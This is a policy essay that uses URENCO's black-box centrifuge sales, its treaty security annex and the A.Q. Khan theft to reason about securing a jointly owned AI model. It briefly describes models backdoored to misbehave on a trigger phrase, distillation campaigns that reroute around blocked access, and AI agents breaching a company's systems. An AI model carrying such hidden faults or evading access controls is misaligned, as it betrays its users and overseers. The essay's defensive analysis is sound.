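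The American government then examines the unusual figure. If it thinks the Europeans may not know the figure, it consults their governments without revealing it, and the European governments try to show that they already know about such cases. If they can't, the data stay in the United States. American officials also check a broad random sample of what has been sent, usually once a year. The governments wrote several pages of rules for handling a real discovery, although they considered one a "remote possibility".

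Such a guide is possible because a centrifuge plant does the same few things every day. The operator of a shared AI cluster could write one for temperatures, power use and failed accelerators, but could hardly write one for a model's answers. Users value the model partly because it can answer questions that nobody has asked before.

### Can a black box keep its secrets?

Russia's sales to China are the other main example. Habib and colleagues report that Russia built a black-box centrifuge plant there in 1995. By 2011 China had Russian-supplied plants at Shaanxi and Lanzhou. The IAEA inspected Shaanxi but had not chosen to inspect Lanzhou, which China had made eligible for inspection.

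We can't learn much from the Russian or European sales about how a black box would fare with a hostile customer. Glaser points out that the recipients, China, France and the United States, already had nuclear weapons and the trust of their suppliers. None of them needed to copy a centrifuge to get its first bomb. The arrangement may have worked well because these customers had little reason to break it.

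A determined host could open the machines. Glaser thinks this would reveal parts of the design, but not the manufacturing methods and fine tolerances that make an advanced centrifuge reliable. McGoldrick is more worried, because a country could take a machine apart and use what it learned to improve its own centrifuges. Both could be right, since a country with no centrifuge industry might learn little it could use, while one with a working but outdated design might recognise what it was missing.

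The host could also use the plant without understanding the machines. It would remove the inspectors' equipment and either reconnect the pipes for higher enrichment or feed the plant's own product through it repeatedly. According to Habib and colleagues, reconnecting the pipes could take as little as two weeks with preparation, and repeated feeding could take a few hours in the worst case. They got both estimates from Glaser, whose paper three years later gives several weeks and a few days, respectively. Either way, other governments would have little time to react.

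A host that seized a large plant could quickly produce material for many bombs. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that one unit of 500 tonnes of SWU a year, an eighth of their reference plant, could make enough for about 17 bombs a month. The same unit could make enough for only about seven a month from natural uranium, so the higher figure presumably assumes partly enriched uranium. Habib and colleagues note that seizing a plant would at least make the host's intentions obvious. According to McGoldrick, Geoffrey Forden and John Thomson of MIT went further and proposed a multinational plant in Iran with mechanisms to disable or destroy itself.

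The Nuclear Suppliers Group spent years arguing over whether to require black boxes. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that its members refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country that didn't already have a full-scale working plant. Most members objected. In 2008 the United States accepted sales to countries that met certain conditions, including that the equipment be supplied as a black box. Canada opposed the black-box condition because it wanted to be free to buy centrifuges, improve them and compete with the established suppliers.

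Under the compromise, suppliers of existing enrichment technologies would avoid passing on specialised design and manufacturing knowledge "as far as practicable" and would seek terms that prevented copying. The government concerned would propose separate arrangements for new technologies. Turkey objected for a time, but by May 2011 only South Africa was still blocking the draft, because of a condition on IAEA inspection. The G8, which included most of the main suppliers, was already applying the draft. McGoldrick adds that governments might interpret "black box" differently, because the group does not approve individual sales.

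As Canada's objection shows, a customer that uses a black box may get cheap enrichment for decades, but it gives up the chance to learn how to build a better machine. The same would be true of a state that used another country's AI model and never trained its own.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

The question of whether more countries should enrich uranium returned in late 2025. After President Donald Trump met the South Korean president in October 2025, the White House declared support for a process leading to enrichment in South Korea, which earlier American policy had opposed. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, report that Trump has also approved a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Its text was not public in July 2026, but there were signs that it would leave open the possibility of Saudi enrichment. Mintz and Sharp find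 this hard to reconcile with the administration's readiness to use force to prevent enrichment in Iran.

A black-box plant looks like a natural compromise for South Korea and Saudi Arabia, although it would not satisfy a government that wanted the technology itself. It would suit South Korea better. Habib and colleagues suggested allowing such plants only in countries with at least 10 gigawatts of reactors that need enriched fuel, or about ten large reactors. South Korea had 14.3 gigawatts in 2005, while Saudi Arabia was not on their list of countries with nuclear power. If ETC were the supplier, the Quadripartite Committee would have to approve the sale unanimously, so the Netherlands alone could block it even if Washington supported it.

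The supplier might not want to sell anyway. Glaser expects enrichment companies to be reluctant to create a competitor and to prefer expanding their own plants if demand grows. The developer of a leading AI model would have a similar motive to sell access to the model rather than its weights.

### Using a model without holding it

The simplest black box in AI is access through an interface, where the operator keeps the weights and returns only answers. The user doesn't need accelerators or any knowledge of how the developer trained the model. If A, B and C had trained a model and a fourth state, D, wanted to buy access, this would be the easiest way to provide it.

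A customer that rents accelerators to run its own model has the opposite worry, that the operator might look at its data or copy its weights. Hardware-protected computing can reduce this risk. The chip encrypts the model and data in a protected area of memory, so the data centre's staff cannot simply read them. The chip also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, which the customer checks before sending the key that unlocks the data.

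The same method could protect a shared model from the states that host it. Suppose A, B and C encrypt the model's weights and allow accelerators at each site to unlock them only while running approved software. If B seizes its site, it gets the machines but not a readable copy of the model, and it loses access once the machines need the key again. A shared cluster could be safer in this respect than an enrichment plant, since seized centrifuges keep enriching uranium for whoever controls them.

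But whoever holds the key to the model can also cut off the others. If A holds it, B and C depend on A every time their machines restart, even though each has a site. Giving every state a full copy of the key would solve this problem but would also let any of them unlock the model alone.

The states could instead split the key so that any two of them can rebuild it. One method treats the key as the height where a straight line crosses a graph's vertical axis, and gives each state a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so a state learns nothing from its own share. A could then not unlock the weights alone or stop B and C from using them.

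Encryption protects the weights only if the chips work as promised. The accelerators must decrypt the weights to use them, and a host that controls a site for months can attack the hardware directly. Researchers have broken several earlier forms of protected computing, sometimes by tampering with the machine. The three states would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, which vouches for the signed statements and is probably in a fourth country. Encryption would make the weights harder to steal, but it would not guarantee their safety.

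### What a model's answers give away

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, AI developers would have a problem that enrichment companies do not. However closely a power company measures fuel at 4 percent uranium-235, it learns very little about the centrifuge that enriched it. A model's answers are direct examples of what the model can do, and a rival developer can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

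The developer sends the stronger model many questions, x₁, x₂ and so on, and records its answers, y₁, y₂ and so on. It then adjusts its own model to make those answers more likely, usually by reducing the quantity

L = −Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where q(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that its own model gives to the stronger model's answer. L falls as the new model gets better at reproducing the answers. If the questions are varied enough, the new model also learns to give similar answers to questions that were not in the collection. The developer never sees the original weights or learns exactly how its rival trained them, but it acquires part of the ability that made them valuable.

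In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text, on average a little less than an English word) from these models over millions of exchanges. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

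According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. They also collected the models' written-out reasoning, from which a developer can learn more than from a final answer. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to using it to copy restricted abilities in breach of the American companies' terms.

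China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competitors. Its response defends the practice more than it denies that Chinese companies engage in it.

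It is harder to establish how much distillation explains China's progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it significantly reduces the time and money these companies need to train a frontier model. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a company still needs good engineers, many accelerators and a capable model of its own to use the answers. But even if distillation gave a rival only part of its improvement, A, B and C would have a problem, because the rival would get that part without paying for the cluster.

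### Limiting distillation inside a partnership

A limit on the number of questions would do little to stop a member from distilling the shared model. Suppose that A gives a million public employees access, and that each asks ten questions a day and receives answers of 500 tokens. A receives:

1,000,000 × 10 × 500 = 5 billion tokens a day

These come from 10 million exchanges. A would therefore receive about as many answers in one day of ordinary government work as the American agencies describe for campaigns lasting nearly two years. Many would be routine emails and summaries, which make poor training material, but A could keep all the useful ones without asking any suspicious questions.

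The operator could look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of difficult mathematics problems from one ministry. To do this, it would have to monitor questions from the members' officials, some of which would concern defence or negotiations with other members. Hardware-protected computing could hide the questions from the operator, but it would also prevent the operator from checking them for distillation. The states would have to choose how much privacy to give up to protect the model.

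They could also hide the model's reasoning and return only final answers. This would make the answers less useful for training, but also harder for officials to check. By contrast, an exporter of enriched uranium can protect its centrifuges without making its fuel worse.

It may be more realistic to let members distil the shared model for their own use. Each state could train smaller, cheaper-to-run models for its schools or hospitals. The founding agreement would forbid it from selling these models abroad or giving them to competitors. Members have a reasonable claim to this benefit because they paid for the original model. The operator could then concentrate on preventing distillation by outsiders and by companies that resell access.

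The ban would still be difficult to enforce. If a company in B released a model that resembled the shared one, A and C might suspect distillation but struggle to prove it, since models trained on similar public text can also give similar answers. The partners could make proof easier by requiring developers that receive special access to keep records of their training data. URENCO's governments have an easier task, because a company cannot produce a working centrifuge just by buying enriched uranium.

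### Trusting a model from the outside

Keeping a model closed also makes it harder for its users to know what they are getting. A power company can measure the uranium-235 in a fuel delivery and reject the delivery if the level is wrong. A state that can only send questions to a model cannot measure the model's honesty or safety in the same way. The developer could have trained the model to favour one member in a trade dispute, or to give worse code to another member's officials. Such faults can also be unintentional, since training can produce behaviour that the developer has not noticed.

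Testing helps, but rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault appears in a fraction p of answers and the tester asks n independent questions, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a faulty answer once in a million times, a tester who asks 100,000 questions has only about a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. A 95 percent chance would require about 3 million questions, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad answer. A deliberate fault could be even harder to find, because someone could train the model to misbehave only after reading a particular phrase, which random questions might never include.

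URENCO's dealings with American regulators suggest a way to help member states decide whether to trust a shared AI model without giving each of them its weights. Each state could appoint a few specialists with security clearance to examine the model at a secure site. They would need access to its weights, its training records and a version without the usual restrictions on its answers. They could then tell their governments whether they trusted the model without revealing how to build it. As at URENCO's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, a few people outside the developer would know some of its secrets and could leak them.

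The members would also need to know that the operator was running the model their specialists had approved. The specialists could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Protected hardware could include this number in its signed statement whenever it loaded a model, and a member could stop using the model if the number did not match the recorded one. This would reveal a substitution, but not a fault the specialists had missed.

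Specialists from A could not fully reassure B, because A might benefit from the fault. B and C would want their own people inside, even if this tripled the number of people who could see the weights. D, which had bought only access to the model's answers, would have to rely on those specialists' reports and its own tests. D could also ask to send a specialist, and A, B and C would then have to decide whether its business was worth the extra risk.

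## The A.Q. Khan theft and the security of a shared project

The specialists who examine a shared AI model could leak its secrets, and so could the engineers, translators and contractors who work around it. URENCO's founders tried to control a similar risk through Annex II of the Treaty of Almelo, which covers classification and security. The treaty had been in force for ten months when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. What he learned there helped Pakistan enrich uranium, and he later helped other countries do the same.

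### The rules in Annex II

Each government names an agency to handle security on its own territory. The three follow a common classification policy, and the annex shows which of their grades are equivalent. A British SECRET document, for example, is GEHEIM in both the Netherlands and West Germany. A government protects its partners' documents as it would its own of the same grade, and always to at least the minimum standard all three have agreed. It may not lower a document's grade without the consent of the country that produced it.

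The members also accept one another's clearances. A British engineer visiting a restricted area at Almelo must hold a British clearance for the area's grade, but the annex does not require the Dutch to vet the engineer again. The British agency confirms the clearance in writing, giving the length of the visit and the highest grade the engineer may see, and the Dutch agency informs the plant.

If a partner's secret goes missing or is reasonably suspected to have leaked, the government must tell the partner's agency without delay. If the secret came from the joint work, it must also tell the Joint Committee. But under the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, only the country where the leak happened can investigate it as a crime and prosecute. The other two may hand over evidence and must be told the outcome.

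These rules work well for documents that cross a border, because an agency at each end is responsible for them. They protect less well against someone hired inside one country. The annex did not require the Dutch to tell their partners whom a Dutch subcontractor employed. The Joint Committee could demand reports from the three agencies, but it had no inspectors of its own to check them.

### Khan in the Netherlands

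The subcontractor was FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that belonged to the VMF-Stork group. It hired Khan to study metals for the centrifuge project. The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the post a low security grade, which called for a simple records check. The domestic security service, the BVD, did the check and found nothing against him. The interior minister explained this to parliament's intelligence committee in October 1979 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*, 1979).

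The minister added that Khan's metal studies had not brought him into contact with vital information. But in the autumn of 1974 Khan spent two weeks translating at the enrichment plant in Almelo. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a history of Khan's Dutch supplier Henk Slebos, states that Khan translated technical documents about the G-2, a German centrifuge. According to a declassified government report cited there, Khan had also researched how to weld pipes for the 4-M, a newer and highly secret design. By 1974 he was doing work that his clearance did not suit, though it may have suited the job FDO hired him for.

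Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice called FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), a review by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, could not establish whether he had named Khan in these calls.

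Khan aroused others' suspicion in October 1975 at Nuclex, a nuclear trade fair in Basel. A security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him moved off centrifuge work that year. The BVD made a second inquiry but could not show that he had obtained vital information. In December he went on leave to Pakistan and did not return.

In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, Veerman gave FDO's parent company a detailed account with a BVD official present. The following year Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking for photographs of items that were state secrets, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority concluded in 2020 that his reports were probably the real reason for his dismissal.

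Another warning concerned Slebos, who had studied with Khan at Delft. Slebos worked for a company that did explosive welding for URENCO's Dutch branch. His employer, Nico Zondag, dismissed him in 1976 after URENCO complained that he kept turning up in places where he had no reason to be. Zondag told Slijper that Slebos later invited him to Pakistan and had a suitcase of drawings of centrifuge parts. When Zondag reported this to the branch's security staff, they asked why he didn't go along and grab the suitcase. This is Zondag's recollection, and there seems to be no independent record of the conversation.

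### A conviction and its reversal

The Dutch government took the case seriously only in 1979, when it became clear that Pakistan was enriching uranium and a German television programme reported on Khan. It appointed a working group of officials and sent their draft report to Britain and West Germany for comment. The intelligence committee disliked having officials look for other officials' mistakes, and would have preferred independent outsiders, appointed as soon as the first reports came in.

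Prosecutors registered a case against Khan in 1981. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. An appeal court annulled the verdict without ruling on his guilt, because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living.

Prosecutors closed the case in 1986. When the Tweede Kamer debated the affair in January 2006, the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended the decision not to prosecute Khan again. He argued that Pakistan would not have extradited Khan and that nobody knew where to send a new summons. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of parliament, pointed out that Khan had visited the Netherlands several times since the case closed, sometimes with official permission. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, the head of the BVD approved at least one visit.

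The criminal file has also disappeared. The national archives inspectorate thought court staff had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out other explanations, such as someone borrowing it and never returning it.

Annex II gave Britain and West Germany little power to respond. They could send evidence to the Dutch prosecutors, but they could not correct the address on the summons or bring their own case, even though some of the designs at risk were German. It is also unclear when the Dutch first told them about Khan. The annex required notice without delay once there was reasonable suspicion of a leak, but the Dutch could perhaps have argued in 1975 that Khan had shown only an unusual interest in centrifuges.

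### What nobody has settled

It is well established that Khan had access to centrifuge documents, asked a colleague for photographs and used his Dutch contacts after he left. It is less certain that he took drawings with him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the official report that parliament received in 1980, in which the working group could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secret information or passed it to a foreign power. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, officials had reported in the internal version as early as July 1979 that Khan had obtained parts of the 4-M design, but the public version did not mention the 4-M.

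The government released the internal report in December 2005, with some names blacked out. A month later the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints and had mostly reconstructed what he needed from memory. Farah Karimi of the Green Left party replied that international inspectors had found matching drawings in Iran, which Brinkhorst denied. Khan's letter to Veerman partly supports Brinkhorst's account, since someone with a full set of drawings would have had less reason to ask for photographs. But a skilled metallurgist who had spent two weeks translating the documents could have taken away a great deal in notes.

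Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, told Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975, and again in 1986, not to detain Khan. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), the Americans suggested in 1975 that keeping Khan out of URENCO would be enough. Dawn quotes Lubbers as saying the Americans wanted to "follow him and get more information". The New York Times had also reported two American interventions, but placed the first in the late 1970s.

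Donner told parliament that Lubbers had been speaking hypothetically, and that intelligence services did not usually call on economics ministers. Neither point is very convincing, since Lubbers's words in Dawn do not sound hypothetical and the economics ministry was responsible for protecting the centrifuge project. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said that the BVD's successor knew of no American request to let Khan go, but he did not rule out contacts with foreign services about the affair.

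Lubbers's account is plausible but unconfirmed. It comes from a minister with direct responsibility, and it fits what happened in 1975, when the Dutch moved Khan to other work without arresting him. But Lubbers was recalling events from up to thirty years earlier, no published document supports his account, and the Dutch may have lacked the evidence to arrest Khan. Even if Lubbers was right, the request would explain only why Khan remained free, not how he had got into Almelo.

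### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan still had to make the machines. Slebos first flew there in late 1976 and became one of Khan's main suppliers, delivering everything from electronics to construction materials. Slijper's report describes a trade involving perhaps a thousand companies. Even FDO sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request, according to a lawyer who represented it, and this led to a separate criminal inquiry.

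Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, was largely based on a URENCO design called CNOR, and its faster successor, the P-2, on the G-2. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, reported that Western officials believed Pakistan gave up on the P-1 around 1985 and turned to the P-2. Khan had returned to Pakistan about ten years earlier. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Khan expanded his business abroad from the second half of the 1990s, and his network sold enrichment technology to at least Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 the authorities seized the BBC China, a ship taking five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in early 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him and confined him to one of his houses in Islamabad. The Dutch government acknowledged in January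 2004 that there were "indications" that URENCO technology had reached all three countries.

Slebos's punishments seem light for so serious a trade. The Dutch authorities caught him exporting illegally in 1983, and he received only a fine. In December 2005 a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000.

### Iraq and the reforms

Iraq obtained URENCO designs in the late 1980s from Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab, specialists who had worked for the German centrifuge contractor MAN Technologie. They gave Iraqi engineers advice and drawings. Schaab also supplied carbon-fibre rotors, and a German court convicted him of treason in 1999. Iraq had tested individual machines but had no working plant when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

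Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that URENCO had greatly improved its security since 1979. Governments had also tightened export controls. They drew up detailed lists of sensitive goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1994 the European Union adopted common rules for goods with both civil and military uses. Under a "catch-all" rule, a government can also stop an unlisted item if it suspects the buyer wants it for a weapons programme.

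The catch-all rule depends on the government noticing the sale and telling the exporter in time. Slebos escaped conviction over one shipment of centrifuge-bearing parts to Pakistan in 2001 because the Dutch government had not told him promptly that the rule applied. Export controls also work only on goods. Brinkhorst admitted that it is much harder to control knowledge in people's heads.

Other changes affected people inside the companies. The environment ministry took over deciding which posts needed vetting from the economics ministry, which also promoted the industry. After the ruling on Veerman, URENCO stated in *Publication by the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority* (2020) that it had a mechanism for employees who felt unable to raise concerns directly. The centrifuge know-how later moved into ETC, which supplies its machines to plant operators as black boxes, so fewer people needed to see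 the designs.

### How much did the theft matter?

Karimi told parliament that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's spying, and there is a good case for this. Both of Pakistan's main centrifuges came from designs that Khan had come across in the Netherlands, and three other countries later bought versions of them. Khan also learned which companies made the parts. Brinkhorst thought this knowledge was probably a large part of what Khan took, and the government withheld the 1979 report for years partly because its details of suppliers and components could have helped others buy the same parts.

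R. Scott Kemp, a scholar of nuclear proliferation, argues that secrecy could not have kept centrifuges from spreading for long. In 1960, while at the University of Virginia, Gernot Zippe described a simple working centrifuge in an unclassified report that circulated widely. Small teams in several countries developed centrifuges from public information. Australia's programme began in the 1960s with two researchers and had no more than six in its first three years. Even Britain's programme, one of the three that URENCO combined, drew on Zippe's report.

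A simple centrifuge does little separative work, however. Zippe's Virginia machine managed about 0.43 SWU a year. A bomb's worth of uranium, about 28 kilograms at 90 percent, takes roughly 5,800 SWU, so a state would need some 13,500 of these machines to make one bomb a year. Zippe's German employer developed an improved machine that did about 1 SWU a year, which reduces the number to about 5,800 machines. Pakistan's P-2 is commonly estimated at 5 SWU a year, so fewer than 1,200 would be enough. The better design would save a lot of manufacturing, but a determined government could manage without it.

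Kemp's examples also include countries with stronger industries than Pakistan had in the 1970s. Iraq is a useful comparison because the head of its centrifuge programme had a copy of Zippe's report, obtained from an Italian on the original mailing list. Iraq still sought out German specialists who had worked on URENCO's machines, so the public report evidently left out information worth paying for.

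The theft probably brought the Pakistani bomb forward by some years and gave the programme better machines, but Pakistan would probably have succeeded eventually without it. India's test of a nuclear explosive in 1974 gave Pakistan a strong motive, and Zia Mian, in a foreword to Slijper's report, mentions more than a hundred Pakistani scientists trained in the United States and more direct help from China. The sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea may be the more important consequence. Khan's network turned the stolen designs into equipment that other governments could order, which let them skip much of the development that Pakistan had needed.

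Secrecy can therefore be worth having even if it only delays others. A delay gives governments time to watch suppliers, negotiate, or change a country's reasons for wanting a weapon. The Dutch had that time after Khan left in 1975 but used little of it.

### Whose lapse was it?

Hiring Khan and deciding how thoroughly to vet him were Dutch responsibilities, not shared ones. A Dutch company employed him, a Dutch ministry set the grade of his post, and a Dutch service vetted him. Responsibility was unclear even within the Dutch government. The interior minister told the intelligence committee that the economics ministry was responsible for protecting the project and the BVD for the quality of the vetting. When the committee could not find such a sharp division in the royal decree that governed the services, the minister replied that it was in a 1949 instruction from the prime minister.

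American officials warned in 1960 that centrifuges were a proliferation threat, and the Dutch agreed to classify their research as a result. By the time FDO hired Khan, the Netherlands had also signed a treaty with an annex on protecting centrifuge secrets. Brinkhorst's 2006 argument that nobody had regarded centrifuges as a proliferation threat before the early 1970s is therefore not a good excuse.

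The leak to Iraq came from Germany, so the weakness was not unique to the Netherlands. In both countries, the people involved had worked for contractors, whose staff had access to URENCO's secrets. A project owned by one country would also need contractors and could make the same mistakes.

But the partnership increased the damage a single mistake could do. The partners had pooled their designs, so Khan could translate papers about a German centrifuge while at Almelo. A leak from a purely Dutch programme would have exposed only Dutch secrets. West Germany had to rely on a Dutch ministry to protect its work, and had no right to ask who was translating it.

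The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, had a similar problem. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had settled in Britain, joined it with the British team and passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on British vetting. Partners save time by accepting each other's clearances, but each then depends on the judgement of the least careful one.

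### Drawings and weights

Suppose someone steals a model with a trillion weights from the cluster that A, B and C own. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model, and two standard servers with eight H100s each could run it. The three states would have used up to 90,000 accelerators to train it.

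Pakistan could not enrich uranium with Khan's drawings or notes until it had found special metals, learned to make the parts and built thousands of centrifuges. This took years and many orders from foreign suppliers, any of which a customs officer or security service might have noticed. A thief with an unencrypted copy of a model's weights and two suitable servers could run the model the same day. Serving millions of users would take far more servers, but a government that wanted help with cyberattacks would not need to do that. Two servers are also much harder to find than the large training clusters that Belfield expects governments to monitor.

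The stolen model would lose some of its value sooner than URENCO's centrifuge designs, which dated from the 1970s and were still useful to Iran decades later. A frontier model may fall behind within a year or two. The thief would also not necessarily learn how the three states had trained the model, and might be unable to build the next one. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid would keep that ability until the grid's operators fixed the faults it exploited.

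The closer parallel to Khan is an employee who leaves with the training methods. These can fit in a notebook or in the employee's memory, but like centrifuge designs, they are of little use without engineers and a lot of equipment. In a shared project, encryption and limits on copying would help protect the model weights, while protecting the methods would depend mostly on choosing staff carefully and dividing knowledge among them.

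In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to TechSpot, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer has since pleaded not guilty. A recording of executives would be more likely to reveal plans and methods than weights.

In the same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk, and Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

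Neither company found that anyone had taken weights, so these incidents are not AI equivalents of the Khan case. They show that the danger can come from an employee or through an outside supplier, as it did at URENCO. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company also needs good records to conclude that nothing was taken. In 1975 the BVD investigated Khan and could not establish that he had obtained anything vital.

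### How to protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, is the most detailed public study of the problem. It sets out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The researchers thought that no company could reach the highest level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A government-owned project would have an advantage because its members already have such agencies and the legal power to vet staff.

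The study also recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. This is harder for A, B and C because they want a copy at each of three sites. Suppose that 100 people at each site have enough access to leak the model, and that each has one chance in 10,000 of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent a year, or 26 percent over ten years. With ten people at each site, the ten-year chance would fall to about 3 percent. The real odds are unknown, but giving fewer people access would substantially lower the risk whatever they are.

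The states could also require two people, from different countries, to approve any copying of the weights. A dishonest employee could then not copy them alone, and a government could not get a copy by pressuring only its own citizens. This rule would complement the split encryption key, which no state could rebuild alone.

Because the weights are so large, the operator can also slow their removal by limiting how much data leaves the site each day. In the earlier example, a million public employees in A received 5 billion tokens of answers a day, which is 20 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. If A's site could send out no more than 40 gigabytes a day, a terabyte would take at least 25 days to leave through that connection, giving the operator time to notice. Anthropic announced similar limits in May 2025.

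A strict limit would not work on the connections between the three sites, however, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data to train a model together. The operator could restrict those lines to approved machines and encrypt the traffic, but the lines would have to stay fast, which would leave some risk of theft. The states could avoid that risk by training each model at a single site, but training would be much slower than on all 90,000 accelerators.

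### Rewriting Annex II for A, B and C

The founders of a shared cluster could keep much of Annex II, because they would still need common grades, a responsible agency in each state and a duty to report losses. The changes proposed here are inferences from the Khan case, and most would give the partners more say over what happens on one another's territory.

Vetting should depend on what a person has access to, and the agency should repeat it whenever that access changes. Suppose a contractor in B hires an engineer to maintain the cooling system, and B gives the post a low clearance grade. Two years later, the contractor lends the engineer to a team that repairs the servers holding the weights. The old clearance would still count if vetting were based on the original job. A rule based on access would bar the engineer from the server room until B had done a fuller check and told A and C. For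 the few posts with access to the weights, A and C could also have a right to object.

A small joint inspectorate could check that the agencies and contractors follow the rules. URENCO's Joint Committee could ask the Dutch agency for a report on FDO only if it had a reason to. Inspectors who could visit without notice and read the access records might have found that Khan, a metallurgist with a low-grade clearance, was translating secret papers. Governments would resist letting foreigners examine their contractors, but they would be asking their partners to trust those contractors with information that nobody could recover after a leak.

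Veerman's experience suggests that staff should also be able to report a suspicion to someone outside their company and country. An employee in B could go to the joint inspectors, who would inform all three agencies and protect the employee from dismissal. It is doubtful that this channel would have stopped Khan, since Veerman's early calls were anonymous and may not have named him, but it would have made the calls harder for one company to ignore.

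The three states would also need to report suspicions sooner than Annex II requires. URENCO's governments could spend months deciding whether a suspicion was reasonable, because turning a stolen drawing into a plant would take years. A, B and C might have only hours to change the keys, close connections and find out which copy had leaked. If the model could attack computer systems, they would also have to warn the people who run them. The agreement could let the operator do all of this without waiting for a vote.

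Prosecution is more difficult. The state where a leak happens will usually have the witnesses and the evidence, so it makes sense for that state to prosecute first. But the other two could have the right to prosecute if it declined to or if its case collapsed over an error like the one in Amsterdam. All three would have to make the same conduct a crime and agree to extradite suspects to one another. Even this would not help if the thief reached a fourth country that refused to send them back, as Pakistan did with Khan.

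Annex II has no penalty for a government whose carelessness exposes its partners' secrets. West Germany could complain about the handling of its G-2 papers, but the annex did not entitle it to compensation or let it stop sharing new designs. A, B and C could agree that a state with a serious lapse would receive no new weights until the inspectors were satisfied with its security. If they copied URENCO's voting rule, however, the careless state could veto its own suspension, so the other two would have to make the decision.

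## Inspection and the limits on military use

Annex II protects centrifuge secrets from outsiders. Articles VI and VII of the Treaty of Almelo cover the members' own use of centrifuges. Article VI restricts their use for nuclear weapons, and Article VII provides for inspectors to check that the members comply. Neither article mentions fuel for military reactors. In June 2026, the British government asked URENCO to help it produce some.

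### What Article VI forbids

In the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the three governments promise that nobody will use the partnership's know-how, equipment or uranium to help a state without nuclear weapons acquire them. The promise covers any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, expressly including members of the partnership. West Germany and the Netherlands therefore may not use the technology to build a bomb. The restriction does not apply to Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952.

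The governments also promise that URENCO will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The promise covers only the joint companies, and it depends on the uranium's intended use as well as its enrichment level.

| Use of the centrifuges | Does Article VI forbid it? |
|---|---|
| URENCO makes 90 percent uranium for British warheads | Yes |
| URENCO makes 90 percent uranium for British submarine reactors | No, because a reactor is not an explosive |
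| The British government makes uranium for submarines or warheads in a plant of its own | No, because the plant is not URENCO's and Britain already has weapons |
| The German government makes uranium for a bomb in a plant of its own | Yes |

The ban on commercial enrichment outside the partnership doesn't catch a British military plant either, since the plant would not be selling anything.

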